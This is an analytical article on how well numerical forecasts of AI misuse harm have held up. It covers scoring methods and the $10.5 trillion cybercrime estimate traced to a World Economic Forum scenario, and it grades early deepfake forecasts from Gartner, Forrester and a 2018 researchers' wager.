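# How well quantitative forecasts of AI misuse harms have held up

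## What these forecasts predict and how to score them

Since the late 2010s, consultancies, security firms, police agencies, researchers and forecasting panels have published numerical forecasts of AI misuse harm, meaning the damage people do when they deliberately use AI for fraud, deception or attack. The term excludes accidents and AI acting on its own. Some forecasts of total losses have come close to the recorded figures, mostly where they extended an existing trend. Forecasts of what AI itself would contribute have fared worse, and many are impossible to score because the data seldom show whether a criminal used AI and never show what the criminal would have done without it.

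Some AI companies and governments want to use such numbers to set in advance the amount of harm at which a developer must add safeguards. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the research organisation GovAI, proposes estimating AI's contribution by multiplying the baseline, the level of harm without that contribution, by the percentage by which AI raises it. Its central estimate of the baseline for cybercrime worldwide is $500 billion a year, so a 20% rise would mean $100 billion of extra damage a year. Most published forecasts do not separate these two inputs, which causes much of the confusion about their accuracy.

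### Three claims in one sentence

A forecast such as "AI fraud will reach $20 billion" can mean three things. The first is that all fraud, by whatever method, will total $20 billion. The second is that AI-enabled fraud will cost that much. A crime is AI-enabled if the criminal used AI at some step, even if the crime would have happened without it, and the AI share is the part of the total that comes from such crimes. The third is that AI will cause $20 billion of fraud that would not otherwise have occurred. This increase is AI's uplift.

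A hypothetical example shows how much these can differ. Fraudsters in a country steal $10 billion in 2024, and an analyst predicts that "AI fraud will reach $20 billion by 2028". In 2028 fraudsters steal $20 billion, and investigators find that they used AI in cases worth $6 billion. Without AI, fraudsters would have stolen $18 billion that year.

| What the analyst may have meant | Amount in 2028 | Result |
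|---|---|---|
| All fraud will total $20 billion | $20 billion | Correct |
| AI-enabled fraud will cost $20 billion | $6 billion | More than three times too high |
| AI will add $20 billion of fraud | $2 billion | Ten times too high |

The $10 billion rise in fraud since 2024 does not measure uplift either, because $8 billion of it would have happened without AI.

Real forecasts are often just as ambiguous. In 2024 the consultancy Deloitte predicted that by 2027 generative AI "could enable fraud losses to reach US$40 billion" a year across US banks and their customers, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. The word "enable" fits all three meanings. The 2023 figure suggests the first, because it is close to the $12.5 billion in reported losses from internet crime of every kind that the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives for that year. But *Deepfake Scams Are Reshaping Financial Crime*, a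 page by DuckDuckGoose, a company that sells deepfake detection, presents the same $12.3 billion as the starting level of "deepfake-enabled financial crime" (a deepfake is synthetic video, image or audio that imitates a real person). A forecast about a total thus became a claim about one kind of AI-enabled crime.

### Forms of forecast and how to score each

Scoring a forecast requires a resolution source, the dataset or report used to judge whether the forecast came true. Organizers of forecasting tournaments name one in advance, but headline forecasts are often published without one. Whoever checks such a forecast later has to choose a source, and that choice can determine whether the forecast is judged correct.

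The most common form is the point forecast, a single number for a single date. The natural score is the ratio of forecast to outcome, so 1 is a perfect hit, 2 means the forecast was double the outcome, and 0.5 means it was half. Ratios suit this field better than differences because the quantities range from millions of dollars to trillions. Some forecasters also give a compound annual growth rate (the constant yearly rate that would take the starting figure to the final one), which allows a partial check before the final date. For example, growth from $10 billion to $20 billion in four years is about 19% a year, so the total should be about $14 billion after two years.

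Some forecasters publish an interval instead, which is scored by whether it contains the outcome. If a forecaster attaches 90% confidence to each interval, about nine in ten should contain the outcome. Checking this takes many intervals, so one success is weak evidence. A wide interval is also easier to get right, and the 90% interval that Lukosiute and colleagues place around their $500 billion baseline runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

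A scenario forecast looks like an interval but is weaker because it usually gives no probabilities. It describes a set of outcomes under stated assumptions, such as slow or fast adoption of AI by criminals. Readers can later check which scenario came closest, or whether the outcome fell outside them all, but without probabilities they can't tell whether the forecaster was overconfident.

For a forecast that an event will happen with some probability, the standard measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For a forecaster who gave 80% to an event that then failed to happen:

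(0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

If the event had happened, the score would have been (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, which is a useful baseline. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, reports that superforecasters averaged 0.086 on the benchmark ForecastBench, after adjusting for question difficulty. Superforecasters are generalists selected for their accuracy in past tournaments.

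The Brier score squares the error so that forecasters expect the best score when they report what they believe. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, describes a simpler rule that lacks it, under which the score is the probability given to what actually happened and higher is better. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes in an 80% chance expects 0.68 points for saying so and 0.80 for claiming certainty. Under the Brier score, the same forecaster expects a penalty of 0.16 for saying 80% and 0.20 for claiming certainty. But the Brier score still separates forecasters poorly on rare disasters. If a catastrophic attack does not occur, a forecaster who gave it 5% scores 0.0025 and one who gave it 1% scores 0.0001, and it would take a very long series of such questions to tell which of them had the better judgement.

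The last type is the conditional forecast, which predicts one quantity if something else happens, such as the cost of fraud if AI progress is rapid. It can be scored only if the condition is met. Uplift is the difference between two conditional forecasts, one for a world with the AI and one for the same world without it. Only one of these conditions can be met, so the other half of the comparison is always an estimate.

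### The comparison with the earlier trend

A forecast may score well just because a steady trend continued. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022. Anyone who then predicted further growth was likely to be right, whatever they believed about AI.

The remedy is to compare each forecast with a mechanical one, which extends the growth rate from the years before the forecast to the target date, and see which is closer to the actual figure. If fraud in the invented country had been growing by 16% a year before 2024, the mechanical forecast for 2028 would have been $18 billion. The analyst's forecast of $20 billion was better, but it should get credit only for the $2 billion improvement, not for the whole $10 billion rise.

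Simple baselines can be hard to beat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions on AI progress, climate technology, weapons and other subjects. On the 38 questions with known outcomes, individual forecasters beat neither a rule that assumed no change nor one that extended the current trend. The median of all their forecasts did much better, but it did not clearly beat trend extension. This is partly because many of the questions concerned quantities that change slowly, as yearly crime totals often do.

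The result of this comparison depends on which years are used to calculate the trend. A gap between the trend and the outcome is not by itself evidence about AI, because cryptocurrency, inflation, policing and victims' willingness to come forward also affect the totals.

### What the outcome data count

Forecasts of fraud in the United States are usually resolved using data from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which has taken complaints from victims since 2000. FBI analysts review complaints as appropriate, assign each a crime type and an adjusted loss, and publish yearly totals.

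Complaint data mostly understate losses, because most victims never complain. Lukosiute and colleagues cite the head of IC3 as saying that complaints in 2016 came from only 10% to 12% of US victims. They find the basis for that figure unclear, but say it roughly matches British estimates. The data can also overstate losses, because victims may later get money back. This happens in some cases of business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to have a payment redirected.

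Under-reporting would do little harm to a forecast of growth if victims always reported the same share of losses, but that share can change. If it rose from 10% to 12%, recorded losses would rise by a fifth with no change in crime. Estimating total losses is no easier. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* multiplies IC3's 2025 total by 7.1 to reach $148.2 billion. Any single multiplier assumes that unreported losses resemble reported ones, but people who lose large sums are probably more likely to complain, which would make the corrected figure too high. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, puts the true cost to people aged 60 and over between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, depending on the method, so a forecast could be wrong by a factor of eight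 and still fall within that range.

Complaints are an even weaker measure of the AI share. IC3 labels a complaint "AI Related" if it refers to artificial intelligence at all. The FBI believes many victims do not realise how far AI was involved, and the label misses them. It would also include someone who lost money to a sham "AI trading" fund whose operators used no AI. The agency has no figures under this label for 2023 or 2024, so there is no earlier trend to extend.

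Victimisation surveys avoid the reporting problem by asking a sample of people or businesses whether they have lost money, but scaling the answers up to a whole population can magnify errors. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, show that if one person in a survey of 1,000 claims a $50,000 loss, that claim averages $50 per respondent and produces a national estimate of $10 billion for a population of about 200 million. They found that one or two unverified answers supplied most of the total in many surveys. For a rare crime, mistaken or invented answers can outnumber true ones at any sample size.

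These faults tend to inflate a survey's result, but refusals to answer can distort it in either direction. In *Cybercrime*, Douglas Thomas, an economist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reanalyzed a survey sent to 36,000 businesses, of which 8,079 replied. He estimated that cybercrime cost US industry $167.9 billion in 2016 if the businesses that didn't reply had lost nothing, and $770 billion if they resembled those that did. Thomas argues that common estimates are too low. The low figure rests on an extreme assumption, but the high one would be too high if businesses with nothing to report were less inclined to reply.

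Incident databases compile known cases from news reports and official disclosures. They miss small and unpublicised cases, so their counts are too low and their average losses are too high. They include the Hong Kong employee who sent fraudsters $25 million in January 2024 after a deepfaked video call, but probably not someone who loses $500 to a cloned voice. The number of entries can also grow just because journalists have become more interested in AI.

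Security companies also have telemetry, the data their products gather from customers' systems. It is plentiful and quickly available, but it mostly counts attempts, and an attempt that the software blocked may have caused no harm. It also misses attacks that the software fails to recognise, and customers are not a random sample. Growth rates are hard to interpret without the underlying counts. DuckDuckGoose reports a 700% increase in deepfake attacks on financial technology firms during 2023, which could be a rise from 10 to 80 or from 10,000 to 80,000. Lukosiute and colleagues add that vendors gain publicity from large damage figures, so vendors' estimates may be too high.

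Forecasts about disinformation need different evidence, usually the number of AI-made items among the false claims that fact-checkers have examined. Fact-checkers have small staffs and pick claims that are already spreading in public, so their counts miss most of what circulates, especially in private messages, and any fake good enough to pass as real. The counts also don't measure how many people believed the items.

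None of these sources measures uplift, and Lukosiute and colleagues judge cybercrime data too incomplete for gradual AI-driven increases to show up directly.

### Which forecasts people remember

The forecasts still repeated years later are not a fair sample of those made. Deloitte's work included a conservative figure of about $22 billion for 2027 as well as the $40 billion figure. Biometric Update, a trade news site, put the $40 billion in its headline and the $22 billion further down, and other companies went on to repeat the larger number.

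Selection of this kind can make a whole field look worse than it is. Suppose ten analysts forecast a quantity that turns out to be 20, and their answers are spread evenly from 10 to 30. Their average is right, but if the press repeats only the highest answer, the only forecast on the public record is 50% too high. A history built from the most cited numbers will therefore tend to overstate how much forecasters exaggerate. It will also tend to leave out the low forecasts that proved wrong, since hardly anyone quoted them. Tournaments that publish every question and the full spread of answers are much less exposed to this bias.

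## 2011 to 2025: Trillion-dollar estimates of cybercrime

Some of the most widely repeated forecasts of cybercrime make no separate claim about AI, but they can serve as a baseline for estimates of what AI will add. They come from Cybersecurity Ventures, an American research and publishing company. In 2016 the company estimated that cybercrime had cost the world $3 trillion in 2015 and forecast that it would cost $6 trillion a year by 2021. In November 2020 it forecast $10.5 trillion a year by 2025, which would be about 9% of world GDP, or roughly $1,300 per person.

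### Where the first $3 trillion came from

All the later figures depend on the first one. Gary Warner (2021), a cybercrime researcher, used the company's footnotes to trace that figure to its origin in his blog post *Say $6 Trillion Again ... I DARE you*.

Morgan's source for the $3 trillion was a January 2016 Microsoft blog post that Pete Boden, a general manager at the company, wrote to advertise a webinar. In his only sentence on the subject, Boden wrote that the World Economic Forum estimated "the economic cost of cybercrime to be $3 trillion worldwide". He did not say what year or conditions the estimate applied to.

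The Forum had published its figure in January 2014 in *Risk and Responsibility in a Hyperconnected World*, a report written with the consultancy McKinsey. The figure was the value, about $3 trillion, that the world economy would forgo by 2020 in one scenario, not an estimate of what crime cost. The two organisations expected cloud computing, big data and similar technologies to create between $9.6 trillion and $21.6 trillion of value. In the scenario, attackers outpace defenders and carry out more destructive attacks, and a wave of new regulations and corporate policies follows, which slows innovation.

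The press release for that report, the World Economic Forum's *Increased Cyber Security Can Save Global Economy Trillions* (2014), supports Warner's main point, though he simplifies a little. He writes as if only regulation could cause the loss, but the Forum also mentioned companies' own policies. He also reads the $3 trillion as a six-year total, or $500 billion a year. (His post mistakenly says "$500 Million".) The Forum's phrase was "aggregate impact", which could instead mean a sum across technologies. On either reading, the figure describes growth that might not happen, not money that criminals had taken in 2015.

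The Forum's publicity made this mistake easier to make. A summary point at the top of the press release attributes a $3 trillion loss to delays in adopting security measures, without mentioning the regulations or the date. Boden's sentence kept none of the original meaning, although another Microsoft page, *Security*, kept part of it by describing the $3 trillion as "lost economic value" over the next few years. Morgan then attached the number to a single year, so within about two years of the Forum's report, a conditional forecast was being presented as a measurement of past losses.

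### From $3 trillion to $12.2 trillion

According to Warner, the company doubled the $3 trillion because it expected the number of people online to double between 2015 and 2021. Warner mocks this step, but losses may well grow roughly in line with online activity. Ross Anderson and eight colleagues found in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) that payment fraud had more than doubled in value in seven years while falling slightly as a share of all payments. The starting figure is the more serious fault, because if it is ten times too high, every later figure will be ten times too high as well, even if the growth rate is exactly right.

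The forecast for 2025 amounts to growth of 15% a year for four years:

$6 trillion × 1.15⁴ = $10.5 trillion

In May 2025 the company extended the series to 2031 at a much lower rate. Braue (2025), in *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031*, gives growth of 2.5% a year:

$10.5 trillion × 1.025⁶ = $12.2 trillion

| Forecast made | For the year | Cost per year | Yearly growth from the previous figure |
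|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2015 (starting figure) | $3 trillion | – |
| 2016 | 2021 | $6 trillion | 12% |
| 2020 | 2025 | $10.5 trillion | 15% |
| 2025 | 2031 | $12.2 trillion | 2.5% |

Braue explains the slowdown by saying that "there is only so much money to steal". This fits poorly with the company's definition of cost, which includes losses other than stolen money, such as lost productivity, forensic investigation, legal costs and reputational harm. Braue also reports that generative AI already helps criminals run more convincing campaigns, but he gives no calculation to explain why the forecast growth rate drops by five-sixths just as they adopt it.

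In October 2019 Morgan also predicted that ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays, would cost $20 billion in 2021, or 0.33% of the $6 trillion he predicted for all cybercrime that year. Warner calls ransomware the leading source of damage and concludes that the other 99.7% is "Thin Air". The percentage alone doesn't prove this, because Cybersecurity Ventures also counts fraud, embezzlement and the theft of intellectual property. But those other costs would have to reach $5.98 trillion, and the company has not shown how they do. Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates of cybercrime costs and listed the $9.5 trillion figure for 2024, which the security company eSentire published with Cybersecurity Ventures, among those with no published methods.

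Some companies even misstated what the total covered. Warner found a headline in which the antivirus company AVG announced that ransomware alone would cause $6 trillion of damage by 2021, 300 times Morgan's own forecast for ransomware.

### How the forecast came to be called correct

*Cybercrime emerges from the dark web*, a 2026 article in World Finance, said that many people had thought the $10.5 trillion forecast was wildly exaggerated, but that it was turning out to be "absolutely correct". As evidence, it cited an "actual" cost of $9.5 trillion in 2024 and growth on target for 2025.

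But the $9.5 trillion was Cybersecurity Ventures' own forecast, not a measurement. Growth of 15% a year from $6 trillion in 2021 gives $9.1 trillion in 2024, so the company was likely to publish a figure close to $9.5 trillion whatever criminals did. Comparing one of its forecasts with another shows only that the company was consistent. The article also treated the $3 trillion for 2015 as a fact, so every point on its trend line came from Cybersecurity Ventures.

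The article also mentions more than 22,000 incidents at organisations in 2025 and an average cost of $4.44 million per attack. Multiplying these gives about $98 billion, or 1% of $9.5 trillion. The incident count is far from complete, so this is not an estimate of the true total. But for the $9.5 trillion figure to be right, cybercrime outside that count would have to cost almost a hundred times as much as the incidents in it.

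The company did not offer better evidence after the target year had passed. In February 2026, Cybercrime Magazine's *The Cascading Economic Ripple Effects Of Cybercrime* (2026) summarised a blog post by another firm, BitGuardian, which described the forecast as a benchmark that "was never just about a number" but was "a call to action". The magazine listed organisations that had cited the forecast, including the World Economic Forum, whose 2014 scenario had supplied the original $3 trillion. Microsoft also returned to the figures, repeating the whole series of $3 trillion, $6 trillion and $10.5 trillion in *Building a safer world with our partners*. A reader who saw the number on both the World Economic Forum's and Microsoft's sites could easily mistake them for two independent confirmations.

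A fair test of a forecast needs a resolution source that the forecaster does not control. Lukosiute and colleagues took the $16.6 billion of losses that victims reported to the FBI's IC3 in 2024, multiplied it by 10 for under-reporting and by 3.8 to scale from the American economy to the world's, and got about $631 billion. They have only low to moderate confidence in that method, and their preferred estimate is about $500 billion a year. The company's forecast for 2025 is 21 times that estimate. But both of their figures leave out indirect costs, so the forecast may be off by less, depending on how large those costs are.

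### What researchers could measure

Trillion-dollar claims are older than Cybersecurity Ventures. In 2009 an AT&T executive told a US Senate committee that cybercrime brought in about $1 trillion a year, while a Cisco fellow put that year's losses at $560 million. Florêncio and Herley collected these and other claims in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011) and argued that the underlying surveys could not support such estimates.

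One unverified claim of $50,000 can add $10 billion to a national estimate. Other people's understatements won't offset it, because a reported loss has no upper limit but can't be less than zero. In a 2006 Federal Trade Commission survey of about 5,000 people, researchers discarded two answers as invalid. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimated cost of identity theft, about tripling it.

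Honest answers cause trouble too, because a few victims bear most of the losses. Florêncio and Herley describe this with a Pareto distribution, a standard model of very unequal quantities. The share W of all losses borne by the worst-hit fraction P of victims is

W = P^((α − 2)/(α − 1))

where a lower α means greater concentration. For US household wealth α is about 2.32. Suppose that cybercrime losses are equally concentrated and that 2% of the population are victims. A survey of 1,000 people will then contain about 20 victims, and each of them is 5% of that group. With P = 0.05 the formula gives W = 0.48, so almost half of the national estimate rests on one person's answer.

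Concentration can also make an estimate too low, since a small sample may miss the few enormous losses. Lukosiute and colleagues raise this worry about the British business survey they use, which had cost data from fewer than 80 large companies. The criticism does not apply directly to the $3 trillion figure, which did not come from a survey, but it helps explain why critics had no solid figure to offer instead.

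The most careful attempt to estimate the cost of cybercrime was a response to another disputed estimate. In February 2011 Detica, part of the arms company BAE, reported to the British government that cybercrime cost the UK £27 billion a year, or 1.8% of GDP. Detica attributed £21 billion of this to companies' losses from espionage and the theft of business secrets. Experts and the press widely disbelieved the estimate, and the Ministry of Defence's chief scientist asked a group of researchers what the evidence supported.

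*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), by Anderson, Barton and colleagues, examined each type of crime separately, dividing its cost into direct losses, indirect losses and spending on defence. It found that tax and welfare fraud, old crimes that had become "cyber" mainly because people now file their forms online, cost a typical citizen a few hundred dollars a year. Payment-card fraud and similar offences cost a few dollars, and crimes that exist only because of the internet cost tens of cents. The 2019 study raised the figure for payment-card fraud and similar offences to tens of dollars but found the same overall pattern, although about half of all property crime had by then moved online.

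Warner contrasts this method of adding up separate categories with the company's reliance on a single sentence. But Anderson and colleagues left totals out of their table because they feared that others would quote them without the caveats. People had already begun to quote claims of this kind that way, and would soon do the same with the Forum's.

Adding up their global figures anyway, just to see the order of magnitude, gives about $225 billion a year. Two-thirds of that is tax and welfare fraud. Many of the entries are rough extrapolations from British data, and the table omits corporate espionage, so the sum deserves little weight as an estimate. Still, $3 trillion is about 13 times as much. *Net Losses*, a 2014 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts the likely cost at more than $400 billion a year, which is also well below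 $3 trillion.

### Whether indirect costs could close the gap

Defenders of the trillion-dollar estimates can fairly object that narrower ones leave out real harm. Cybercrime Magazine cites halted operations, broken supply chains and lost investor confidence. Lukosiute and colleagues accept that indirect costs matter and exclude them only because estimating them depends so much on judgement. World Finance reports that a ransomware attack in 2025 cost the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover about $2.2 billion in lost production, and that the British government provided a £1.7 billion emergency loan to support the company and its suppliers.

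Anderson and colleagues report that the network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million. Spending on spam prevention probably exceeded $1 billion, so the cost to society was hundreds of times the criminals' income.

If direct losses, response and defence come to about $500 billion, indirect costs would have to be $10 trillion, or 20 times as much, for the total to reach $10.5 trillion. The spam case does not show that this is plausible, because most of the cost there was defence, which the $500 billion already includes. Indirect costs of $10 trillion would equal about 4,500 attacks as costly as the one on Jaguar Land Rover, or 12 a day for a year.

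Economic models offer another check. In 2018 the research organisation RAND published three models of the worldwide cost, including damage that spreads from one industry to others. Schneier's *Estimating the Cost of Internet Insecurity* reproduces RAND's summary, which gives direct costs of $275 billion to $6.6 trillion and total costs of $799 billion to $22.5 trillion. The totals vary widely, but in each model the total is about three times the direct cost. Multiplying $500 billion by RAND's highest ratio, 3.4, gives $1.7 trillion. This is only a rough guide because RAND's categories differ from those of Lukosiute and colleagues, but the ratio would have to be about six times as high to reach $10.5 trillion.

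Lukosiute and colleagues explain that RAND's two higher totals, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion, do not directly support the company's estimate. The model behind the $10.1 trillion leaves out the probability of an attack and counts every asset, even a cornfield, as exposed, so it shows what the world could lose if attackers struck everything. For the $22.5 trillion, RAND's researchers took the proportional losses from about 900 incidents serious enough to enter a commercial database and applied them to whole industries. They were not trying to estimate what cybercrime costs in a normal year.

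Douglas Thomas's work at NIST gives the company better support. He estimated American losses in 2016 at 0.9% to 4.1% of GDP. World GDP was then about $75 trillion, and 4.1% of that is $3.1 trillion, almost exactly the company's figure for 2015. Thomas thinks his numbers are probably too low. They rest on a 2005 survey, and he did not adjust them for the digital economy's 129% growth between then and 2016. Raising his upper figure by that much would bring it to about 9% of GDP, the share the company's forecast implies for 2025.

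A total in the trillions is therefore not absurd, but reaching $10.5 trillion this way requires several generous assumptions: that the 77% of businesses that did not answer the survey lost as much on average as those that did, that losses kept pace with the whole digital economy, and that other countries are as exposed as the United States. Applying Thomas's lower figure to the world gives about $0.7 trillion. The company used none of this work, and its agreement with the top of his range is a coincidence.

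Broad totals can also count money as lost when someone else has gained it. If an attack closes a retailer's website for a month, many customers will buy from its competitors, so the economy loses much less than the retailer does. Adding up lost revenue and reputational damage across all victims therefore overstates the harm to society, and the error is larger when these costs make up more of the total.

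### Vendors' incentives

Security companies benefit when customers believe that cybercrime is enormous. Anderson and colleagues warned that many statistics came from software vendors and police agencies with an agenda, and that some of the errors were intentional. Eric Cole, who runs the security consultancy Secure Anchor, sponsored Cybersecurity Ventures' 2025 report. Braue quotes him in it several times, including as saying that it "wakes people up" to call cybercrime "a trillion dollar problem".

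An estimate published for commercial reasons may be inaccurate, but the motive doesn't prove that it is wrong. McAfee sells antivirus software, yet the estimate of $400 billion on which it partnered with CSIS was less than a seventh of the $3 trillion that Cybersecurity Ventures gave for the following year. Some organisations have reasons to underreport losses. Anderson and colleagues suspected that British banks' fraud losses fell after 2008 partly because the banks were pushing more of the cost onto shops and cardholders.

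Honest mistakes can be just as large. After Dutch police took down Bredolab, a network of hijacked computers, it was estimated to have included 30 million machines. The evidence suggested about 3 million, because one computer can appear under many internet addresses over time and be counted more than once. A published method is therefore a better guide to an estimate's reliability than the publisher's identity. Florêncio and Herley would disregard any survey that doesn't publish its method, and any estimate that reports an average loss without the median or some other measure of concentration.

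### How the baseline affects estimates of AI's contribution

An error in the baseline carries over in full to any estimate of uplift that uses it. If AI raises the cost of cybercrime by 1%, it adds $5 billion a year to a baseline of $500 billion, but $105 billion to a baseline of $10.5 trillion. Measuring the 1% more carefully would not remove this difference.

The choice of baseline could change a decision about safeguards. Adding $100 billion a year in losses would require a 20% uplift with the smaller baseline, but slightly less than 1% with the larger one. Almost any useful improvement in software might give criminals an uplift of that size.

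An inflated estimate of total cybercrime losses makes a small percentage increase look alarming, but it can also make a costly increase look trivial when the dollar amount is known. If investigators established that AI had caused $10 billion of extra losses, that would be a 2% rise on a total of $500 billion but only about 0.1% on $10.5 trillion.

The two inputs must also cover the same kinds of harm. An experiment might show that AI-written phishing emails deceive 10% more people than those written by hand. That percentage could reasonably apply to phishing losses, but not to the legal fees, stolen trade secrets and damaged reputations that the $10.5 trillion also includes. Without a breakdown of the total, nobody can tell how much of it the 10% should apply to.

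## 2017 to 2021: The first deepfake forecasts

The trillion-dollar totals included no separate figure for AI. Analysts and researchers began to publish numbers about synthetic media in late 2017, around the time an anonymous Reddit user called "deepfakes" gave the technology its name. Their forecasts were mostly about deceiving the public and defrauding companies, although most deepfakes made in those years were pornographic.

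### The 2018 wager

In June 2018 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported a bet among researchers who studied AI and its effects on society. Climateer Investing's *Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal* (2018), a blog post that reprints part of the article, gives the terms. The "yes" camp bet that by the end of the year someone would make a deepfake about a political candidate that received more than two million views before anyone debunked it. If they won, they would get Manhattan cocktails; otherwise, the "no" camp would get tiki drinks.

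Those who bet "yes" lost. In December, Tim Hwang (2018) wrote in *Don't Worry About Deepfakes. Worry About Why People Fall for Them* that deepfakes had not appeared in the US midterm elections. Hwang, who directed an AI ethics initiative at Harvard and MIT, was a well-known sceptic and not neutral, but InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election* also found no credible evidence of an effect. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a survey by the Amsterdam detection company Deeptrace, describes several political videos from 2018 and 2019, none of which meets the terms of the bet.

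The threshold was not too high. In May 2019 someone slowed down a video of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, to make her seem to slur her words. On one Facebook page it passed 2.2 million views within 48 hours. The "yes" camp was right that a doctored political video could quickly reach a large audience, but this one needed only basic editing.

The "no" camp deserves only modest credit for winning, because no such video had appeared before and a forecast of no change would also have won. Nobody published probabilities, and people may bet a cocktail for fun. If the drinks were worth about the same, though, a serious bettor on "yes" should have believed the chance was at least 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25 or worse.

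Hwang also bet that deepfakes would make no "significant appearance" in the 2020 elections. He set no threshold this time, so the result is less clear, but he seems to have been right. In October 2020, Malwarebytes' *Deepfakes and the 2020 United States election* reported little beyond a crudely distorted animated image that people were calling the first use of deepfakes for electioneering.

### Gartner on false information

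In October 2017, the research and advisory company Gartner (2017) had made the much broader forecast that by 2022 most people in mature economies would take in more false information than true. According to Fox News' *Fake news is here to stay, study says*, the analysts Magnus Revang and Whit Andrews based this partly on confirmation bias, people's tendency to seek out information that matches what they already believe. Confirmation bias is a reason to expect people to see some false information, but it doesn't explain why most people would see more false information than true, or why this would happen by 2022.

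Nobody can score this forecast, because Gartner did not say how to measure consumption or what counts as false. Gartner explained that the problem went well beyond news, to any digital content that is not "a factual or authentic representation of information". For someone who spends an hour a day on accurate news and two hours on television drama, the forecast had already come true in 2017 if drama counts as false, but that person consumes no false information if only deliberate deception counts. Counting items instead of hours could also change the result.

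Gartner also predicted that by 2020 AI's ability to create fake content would "outpace" its ability to detect it. But in the same press release, Gartner analyst Daryl Plummer said that detection already lagged behind creation. The company was predicting that an existing gap would continue, and it gave no measure of it. A detector's accuracy would not show whether the forecast was right, since a detector can do well on one collection of fakes and badly on another.

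Two of Gartner's supporting predictions were more specific. CIO Insight's *Gartner's Strategic Predictions for 2018 & Beyond* lists a tenfold increase by 2018 in commercial projects to detect fake news, and a law or regulation against false information in a major country by 2020. The first is impossible to check without a starting count. The second came true in 2019, when China made it a criminal offence to publish a deepfake without disclosing it (Letzing, 2021, *How to tell reality from a deepfake?*). However, this prediction was about government action and doesn't measure how much harm occurred.

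### Forrester's $250 million

The first prominent forecast in dollars came in October 2019 from Forrester, another research company. Its *Predictions 2020* said that costs associated with deepfake scams "will exceed $250 million in 2020". The public summary supports this with a single case, in which fraudsters took $243,000 from an energy company. Only Forrester's clients can read the full report.

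Forrester's account of the case describes a German company and "natural language generation", which means software that writes text. But Ajder and colleagues describe a British company whose chief executive took a phone call from someone who sounded like the head of its German parent. The victim's insurer, Euler Hermes, said that the voice was synthetic, but nobody released a recording or other proof. The caller in the forecast's only example may therefore have been a good human impersonator.

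Even if the voice was synthetic, the step from this case to the forecast is very large:

$250 million ÷ $243,000 ≈ 1,030 cases

That is almost three scams a day throughout 2020, each as costly as the one Forrester called "possibly the first of its kind". The total would also equal about 6% of the $4.2 billion in internet crime losses that victims reported to the FBI that year. Many smaller scams could have produced the same sum, and Forrester did not limit its forecast to the United States or to reported losses.

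The forecast is probably too high, but nobody can prove it, because Forrester didn't say what data would settle it and the FBI had no AI label for complaints in 2020. "Costs associated with" scams could also mean spending on staff training and detection software, as well as stolen money. Nextgov's *2020 is the Year Data Gets Weaponized* (2019) widened the claim by reporting that deepfakes in general, not just deepfake scams, would cost businesses more than $250 million.

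Forrester's *Making Reality Unreal* (2023) gives some indirect evidence. Forrester reported that attention to deepfakes had fallen considerably and that most security leaders did not treat them as a high priority. It expected budgets to appear once an attack harmed an organisation "in a material way". If companies had lost hundreds of millions of dollars to deepfakes in 2020, security leaders would probably have been more worried by 2023, unless the victims had not recognised what had happened.

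### Which forecasts can be scored

| Forecast | Deadline | Data that could settle it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political deepfake passes 2 million views before debunking | End of 2018 | Public view counts | Failed |
| No significant deepfake in US elections | 2020 | News coverage, but no agreed threshold | Probably correct |
| Most people consume more false than true information | 2022 | None | Impossible to judge |
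| AI fakes outpace AI detection | 2020 | None | Impossible to judge |
| Tenfold rise in projects to detect fake news | 2018 | None | Impossible to judge |
| Major country passes a law against false information | 2020 | Published laws | Correct |
| Deepfake scams cost more than $250 million | 2020 | None | Impossible to judge, probably too high |

The researchers who bet drinks made a better forecast than the companies that sell predictions. They chose an event that would happen in public and set a number and a date. Their terms still had a gap, because a fake that nobody exposed would have looked like a win for the "no" side. Forrester also gave a figure, $250 million, and a date, but no one was recording the quantity it forecast, so the prediction was harder to test than its precision suggested.

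Forrester reviewed its record in public. In 2016 it said that it aimed for predictions that "can easily prove wrong or right", and it graded that year's set. *Reflections On 2020* (Pollard and Shey, 2021) graded the 2020 predictions. An A meant that Forrester was right and had proof, a B that the evidence was almost conclusive, and a C that there was some evidence but not enough. Publishing these grades was good practice, but Forrester also chose the evidence for them. There was no public record of losses from deepfake scams, so the $250 million prediction could neither earn an A nor clearly fail. Gartner does not appear to have published a comparable review of its 2017 forecasts.

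### What people were making

Ajder and colleagues at Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online in June and July 2019, up from 7,964 the previous December. Of these, 13,254 were on websites devoted to deepfake pornography and 802 on mainstream pornography sites, so 96% of the total was pornographic. On the dedicated sites the researchers examined closely, every subject was a woman. Four of those sites had received more than 134 million views in total.

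That leaves 622 videos. On the 14 YouTube channels Deeptrace analysed, 12% of the subjects were politicians and 2% were business owners. If the same shares held for all 622, about 75 videos showed politicians and 12 showed business owners, together 0.6% of all the deepfakes found. Some of these were satire or art, not attempts to deceive.

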